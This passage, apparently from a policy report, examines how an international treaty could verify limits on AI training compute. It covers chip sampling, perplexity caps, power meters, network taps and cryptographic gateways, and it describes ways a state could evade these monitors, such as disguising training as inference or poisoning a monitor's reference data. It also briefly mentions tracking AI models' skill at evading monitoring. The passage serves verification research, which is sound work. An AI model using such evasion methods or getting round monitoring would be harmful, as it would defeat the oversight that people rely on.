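Shavit assumed a worldwide total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP would then take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

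The next table applies Shavit's formula to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI has counted. These new calculations keep his other assumptions and treat each H100-equivalent as one chip.

| Compute limit (FLOP) | Inspections per year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,500 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 15,400 | 15 |
| 10^25 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10^24 | 1.5 million | 1,540 |

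Every tenfold cut in the limit requires ten times as many inspections. The number of inspections needed each year is roughly 2.4 times the number of training runs at the limit that the world's chips could complete in that time, so it also rises as the stock of chips grows. At a limit of 10^24, inspectors would have to inspect about one in thirteen of the world's chips every year, which would take more than five times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. Governments could afford that if they thought the danger was great enough. Checking the transcripts might be harder, because each inspected chip would hold about three snapshots from the past month, and the trusted clusters would have to trace them all to genuine runs.

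### Old chips, tampering and exemptions

The calculation assumes that every chip takes snapshots and that the Verifier can sample all of them. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips already in use might lack the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to upgrade or even find them. He expected these chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them. Until then, they limit how small a training run the Verifier can detect. Some could be permanently attached to a second processor that logs their activity. Shavit wanted chipmakers to start early because every chip sold without these features adds to the problem, and the stock of chips has grown enormously since he wrote.

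Physical access is a problem even with new chips. Security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and a state has unlimited access to its own chips. Shavit replies that most such attacks damage the chip in ways inspectors would notice, especially if it comes in tamper-evident packaging. That is a good answer to owners who tamper with chips after buying them, but it does not help if the chipmaker has secretly built a way around the logging into the firmware. China would have to trust NVIDIA's firmware, and the United States would have to trust firmware from Chinese chipmakers. Shavit recommends open designs that both sides can examine, but does not solve the problem of sabotage in the supply chain.

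Several owners could also pool their chips, each contributing too few to attract attention. A government could order its companies to do this. Shavit proposes treating the whole world as one Prover, as the table above does. This requires many more inspections, so he expects it to be feasible only for the largest runs.

Exemptions may be the most awkward problem. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish that work from AI training. He would also like to spare schools and small laboratories the cost of compliance. His design therefore exempts some chips, and its guarantee covers only those the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. If just 1 percent of today's stock were exempt, those chips, running together at half their top speed, could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 115 days and 10^24 in under three hours.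 Shavit hopes Verifiers could press owners to submit more of their chips over time, though owners would have to submit almost all of them if the limit were low.

### Whether training compute is still the right thing to limit

Shavit's design depends on the most capable models continuing to need large training runs, which he described as a matter of intense disagreement. Developers now train a model in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. The second stage has become a major source of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem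 before answering.

A limit on total training compute still covers reinforcement learning, provided the treaty counts it and pretraining as one run. The limit may even constrain reinforcement learning quite tightly. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens (words or parts of words) to get one bit of feedback, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token. But a training limit does not cover the compute used to run a finished model, and many models solve harder problems when given more of it.

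OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limiting a different quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is usually given as a logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

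Lower scores are better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. He did not say where the first limit should be, but he expects new "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. Models may reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's scores have been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, scores would fall from 0.8 to 0.70 in less than eight months.

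A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because it doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm lets developers pretrain an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, a FLOP limit becomes ten times too loose.

The weakness of a perplexity limit is that it measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on pretraining.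 According to his figures, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could worsen a model's perplexity at almost no cost without making it less capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example: a model that can never write the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because it gives that text zero probability, but could still be extremely capable. Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from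 what people intend. He would also track the abilities of fully trained models, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the rate at which the best such models improved overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, especially if a limit made companies put all their effort into the later stages of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI.

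Under a treaty between rivals, a state that wanted to cheat would have an incentive to worsen its models' scores, but it cannot undo the operations its chips have performed. Inspectors also could not read the value of H in Shavit's formula directly from a perplexity limit. They would have to estimate the smallest run that could reach the forbidden score, and keep lowering the estimate as algorithms improved.

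Limits on compute can be combined with limits on test scores. Shavit's trusted cluster could test a finished model as well as add up the FLOP used to train it, and his design allows for combined rules, such as a cap on test scores for any model that has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning. Inspectors would then choose which runs to look for based on compute, and what the owner may do with a trained model would depend on its test scores. This seems better than relying on either measure alone, although a state could train a model to do badly on the tests.

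Other proposals would limit AI research itself. In a reply to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman objects that capping the models companies train lets them keep developing better algorithms to use when the cap ends. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would instead cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, and have independent auditors check how the company uses the rest. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare this kind of cap with a rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research. They rate the cap as similarly good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

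Either rule would be harder to verify between states than a limit on training runs. Research consists largely of experiments too small for Shavit's sampling to detect, and the same experiment can serve safety or capability. The Verifier would need to know what declared chips are doing day by day, and for what purpose.

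## Monitoring declared data centres with chip features, network taps and power sensors

Sampling chips, as Shavit proposes, can reveal a large training run weeks after it began. A Verifier who wants to follow declared chips day to day needs monitoring equipment that stays in the data centre. An on-chip mechanism is part of the AI chip, like the firmware that takes Shavit's weight snapshots. An off-chip mechanism is a separate device near the chips, such as a power meter or a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable.

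### Inside the chip or beside it

Leading AI chips already have some useful security features. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run a calculation on secret data without revealing it to each other. They agree on a program, each supplies encrypted data that only this program can unlock, and the chip signs the result to prove which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

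Under a treaty, each chip could sign a certificate for every job, recording the code, data and model used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, predicts that on-chip mechanisms would give the clearest view of a chip's work, since any other device has to infer that work from outside. But the security record of such features is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. Software usually can't fix hardware flaws, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

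Each state would also have to trust the other's chipmakers, as with the firmware in Shavit's design. Open firmware would not remove the need for trust because, as Harack and colleagues point out, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New on-chip features might need the cooperation of companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and chips with those features would take several more years to make up much of the world's stock.

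Some designs would go beyond monitoring and block forbidden work. A 2024 RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and others examined offline licensing, under which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a new licence. A set of proposals by James Petrie and others, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees or FlexHEG, began with sealed servers that block forbidden jobs and now also covers devices that check network traffic. Unlike meters, locks like these would work even on chips that inspectors never find. They would also let whoever controls the licences disable a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

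Off-chip devices avoid the worst of these problems. They can be simple, both sides can examine the design, and older factories can make them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy them with as little as several months of focused work. That seems realistic for power meters but optimistic for network taps. Baker and colleagues say engineers would have to redesign or modify advanced networking hardware to capture all the traffic between AI chips, and some of that hardware comes in the same package as the chip. Precise monitoring might also require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

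### The Oxford scheme

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues combine these devices into a scheme that would let a state prove its compliance without revealing its secrets. As the Prover's chips run, trusted hardware makes cryptographic commitments to the data, code and weights they use. The Prover later sends the real data to a mutually verified data centre, which the parties have built and secured together. Like Shavit's trusted cluster, this data centre checks the data against the commitments and releases only a result, but it can also run tests that the Verifier keeps secret from the Prover.

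The commitments could come from confidential computing in the AI chips or from networking equipment that commits to all the traffic. Confidential computing is available sooner, but it has the security problems described above. The networking equipment uses mature components, but Harack and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of installing it at scale are still unclear. They would like to use both, so that an attacker who defeated one would still face the other. Either way, inspectors would have to examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously for tampering or added cables.

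The scheme rests on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly and greatly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work.

Under these assumptions, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only "limited" verifiability even after those five years.

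The favourable verdict rests on research that nobody has finished. It depends on a jointly built data centre keeping out the best hackers of two rival states, and Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for such a site among the work still to do. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the requirement would fall about 240-fold over the five years before the system was ready.

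### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. Three of the layers are technical and three depend on people.

| Layer | What it could show | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and model behind each job | Making the features secure against a state, and recognising models and data that an operator has disguised |
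| Network taps | Whether the traffic between chips fits the declared jobs | Building the taps, and proving from the traffic that nothing else ran |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running parts of jobs | Whether the declared jobs are genuine and account for all the chips' work | Predicting how much time and power an honest job needs, and spotting data designed to fool a re-run |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence (three layers) | Any kind of violation, if somebody reveals it | Whether a state could keep a small, loyal group silent |

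The personnel-based layers are ready to use now. They also protect the technical layers, since a state would need staff to tamper with chips or sensors. Baker and colleagues expect that it will still be possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the problems in the last column.

The plan is designed to detect large violations, defined as the use of thousands of chips for several months. 3,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. A treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would therefore require these layers to detect smaller violations than their designers intended.

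### Compute accounting

Compute accounting resembles a financial audit. The Verifier estimates how much work the chips did in total, subtracts the declared jobs, and asks about anything left over. The smallest hidden run it can find depends on the error in that estimate. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a data centre runs 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed for 30 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP

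An error of 10 percent is then 10^24 FLOP. That equals the lowest proposed limit on a training run, but is only 1 percent of a run of 10^26 FLOP. The error also grows with the amount of compute under inspection. If the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents ran at the same rate, 10 percent of a month's work would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The small undetected shares at each data centre would be hard to combine into one run, but a government that controlled many data centres could combine some of them.

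Ten percent may be hard to achieve. One method is to count the hours that chips were active and compare them with the shortest time the declared jobs should have taken. Developers commonly reach about 50 percent of top speed in training. If the operator in the example claimed to need the full month at 40 percent but ran the declared work at 50 percent, the chips would be free for six days, enough for another 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Verifier could assume that every operator works at the best achievable speed, but then an honest operator with inefficient software would look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such operators technical help.

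Another method is to work backwards from electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss, using measurements on NVIDIA A100s, the generation before the H100. The difficulty is that operations differ in their energy cost. A single one took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on how many digits the chip used for each number, and to a lesser extent on the numbers themselves. In simplified form, the limit that energy sets is:

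hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + E] / r_hidden

- D is the number of declared operations.
- r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each declared operation might have used.
- E is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything other than calculation.
- r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on hidden work as a share of the operations the chip could perform at full speed in the declared number format. The last column applies those shares to 10,000 H100s over 30 days. It is only illustrative, because the team measured single A100s and has no formula yet for a whole data centre.

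| What the Verifier has (each row adds to the one above) | Hidden work that it cannot rule out | At 10,000 H100s in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A power meter and proof of the declared number format | 116% | 3 × 10^25 |
| Re-runs of the declared work, with the chips' clock speed known | 34% | 9 × 10^24 |
| An assumption that hidden work resembles the AI calculations the team measured | 7.1% | 1.8 × 10^24 |
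| An assumption that the chip was never cold and idle | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10^24 |

The share can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. These figures are worst cases, and the most effective deception the team demonstrated hid 41 percent. But the better figures depend on conditions that nobody can guarantee. No Verifier can yet get a reading of a chip's clock speed that the operator cannot falsify, and without that reading the bound stays near 100 percent even with re-runs. Measuring electricity use alone therefore leaves an error far larger than the 10 percent in the example.

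### Recognising training from its power draw

Power readings may be more useful for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer NVIDIA chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

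Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, which mixed small updates to a model with a lot of ordinary inference. An extra rule, which looks for a brief dip in power when the weights change, raised that to at least 98 percent. But they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so a new disguise might still evade detection. However, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

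A Verifier can't collect examples of every way to disguise training in advance, so Kimpson trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag everything else (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, November 2026). He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it was idle, running a small language model or training it. On the test day he hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

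The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, which makes the false-alarm figure less impressive. The monitor raised no alarms in the remaining half-hour of inference, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

Kimpson also found a more serious weakness. The monitor compares new readings with a reference recording of permitted work, which has to come from the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model while the Verifier is recording, the monitor learns to accept training. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. It still raised no alarms on permitted work, so it seemed to be working perfectly. Running known training as a test can expose certain failures like this, but it did not expose this one, because the monitor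 still detected undisguised training. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recording closely and test the monitor with work that resembles the best-disguised training.

Both experiments put a probe on a single chip. One meter for a whole building would be far cheaper, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated power readings. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. When the simulated operator made no effort to hide, the detection software found at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

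Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked against the software. It concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but over a full day the software detected at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, this variation also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. If that holds for large models, an operator with a fixed stock of chips would need two to four times as long for a forbidden run. Because the software detects a rhythm, it would also flag other work with a similar one.

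### Recording what enters and leaves

Network traffic contains more detail than a power reading. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes a cryptographic commitment to each batch of traffic and sends only that to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the data. The Verifier later picks commitments at random, and the Prover must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the output is the same. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false record.

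In this design, the two sides do not need to trust the same processor, because simple optical splitters give each side a copy of the light signals passing through the gateway. The Prover can confirm that only commitments reach the Verifier, and the Verifier can confirm that the Prover has not altered them.

So far Cankaya and colleagues have built only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, some 8,000 times as much. They note that other engineers have built equipment for parts of the job that runs at 100 gigabits a second, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Storage looks affordable, since even with very wasteful record-keeping the Prover would need about €22.5 million of hard drives for a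 year of traffic, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. Repeating a job does not always produce the same words, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use them to carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the answers repeatable would mostly close this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some. The gateway also cannot detect work whose results stay inside. A state could train a forbidden model and use it in the same building, for instance to do AI research, and send out only short conclusions. Catching that would require compute accounting or taps between the chips, which the team plans to describe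 in later work.

### From one chip to a hostile data centre

Kimpson's language model had 168 million weights, while a leading model has over a thousand times as many and needs thousands of chips to train. He declared three kinds of activity: reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A commercial data centre runs many models for many customers, and the reference recording would have to include every kind of work. When he ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor's alarm was on almost all the time. The alarm was correct because the work was undeclared, but a busy operator who forgot to declare a routine job would also set it off.

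False alarms also multiply with the number of chips. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. A Verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised them together, since a large training run occupies many chips for weeks. Nobody has tested this, and a state that knew the rule could try to spread its training thinly enough to avoid triggering a response.

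The experiments also involved a much weaker opponent than inspectors would face under a treaty. None of Kimpson's disguises changed in response to the monitor, whereas a state could buy the same equipment, practise against it for months and use only the disguises that worked. The state would also control the building, the wiring and the staff. A real building might have batteries or other equipment to smooth its power use, which the simulated one lacked. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators before they could trust a meter.

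The Prover would worry that a foreign sensor could be used to spy on it or sabotage the chips. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, open design, scan the devices before installing them, and take a random sample apart. Inspectors would read the results on site, under supervision, so no device would need an internet connection.

Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting these devices, then having leading security experts or intelligence agencies attack them, and only then manufacturing them in quantity. The 2026 experiments are at the first stage.
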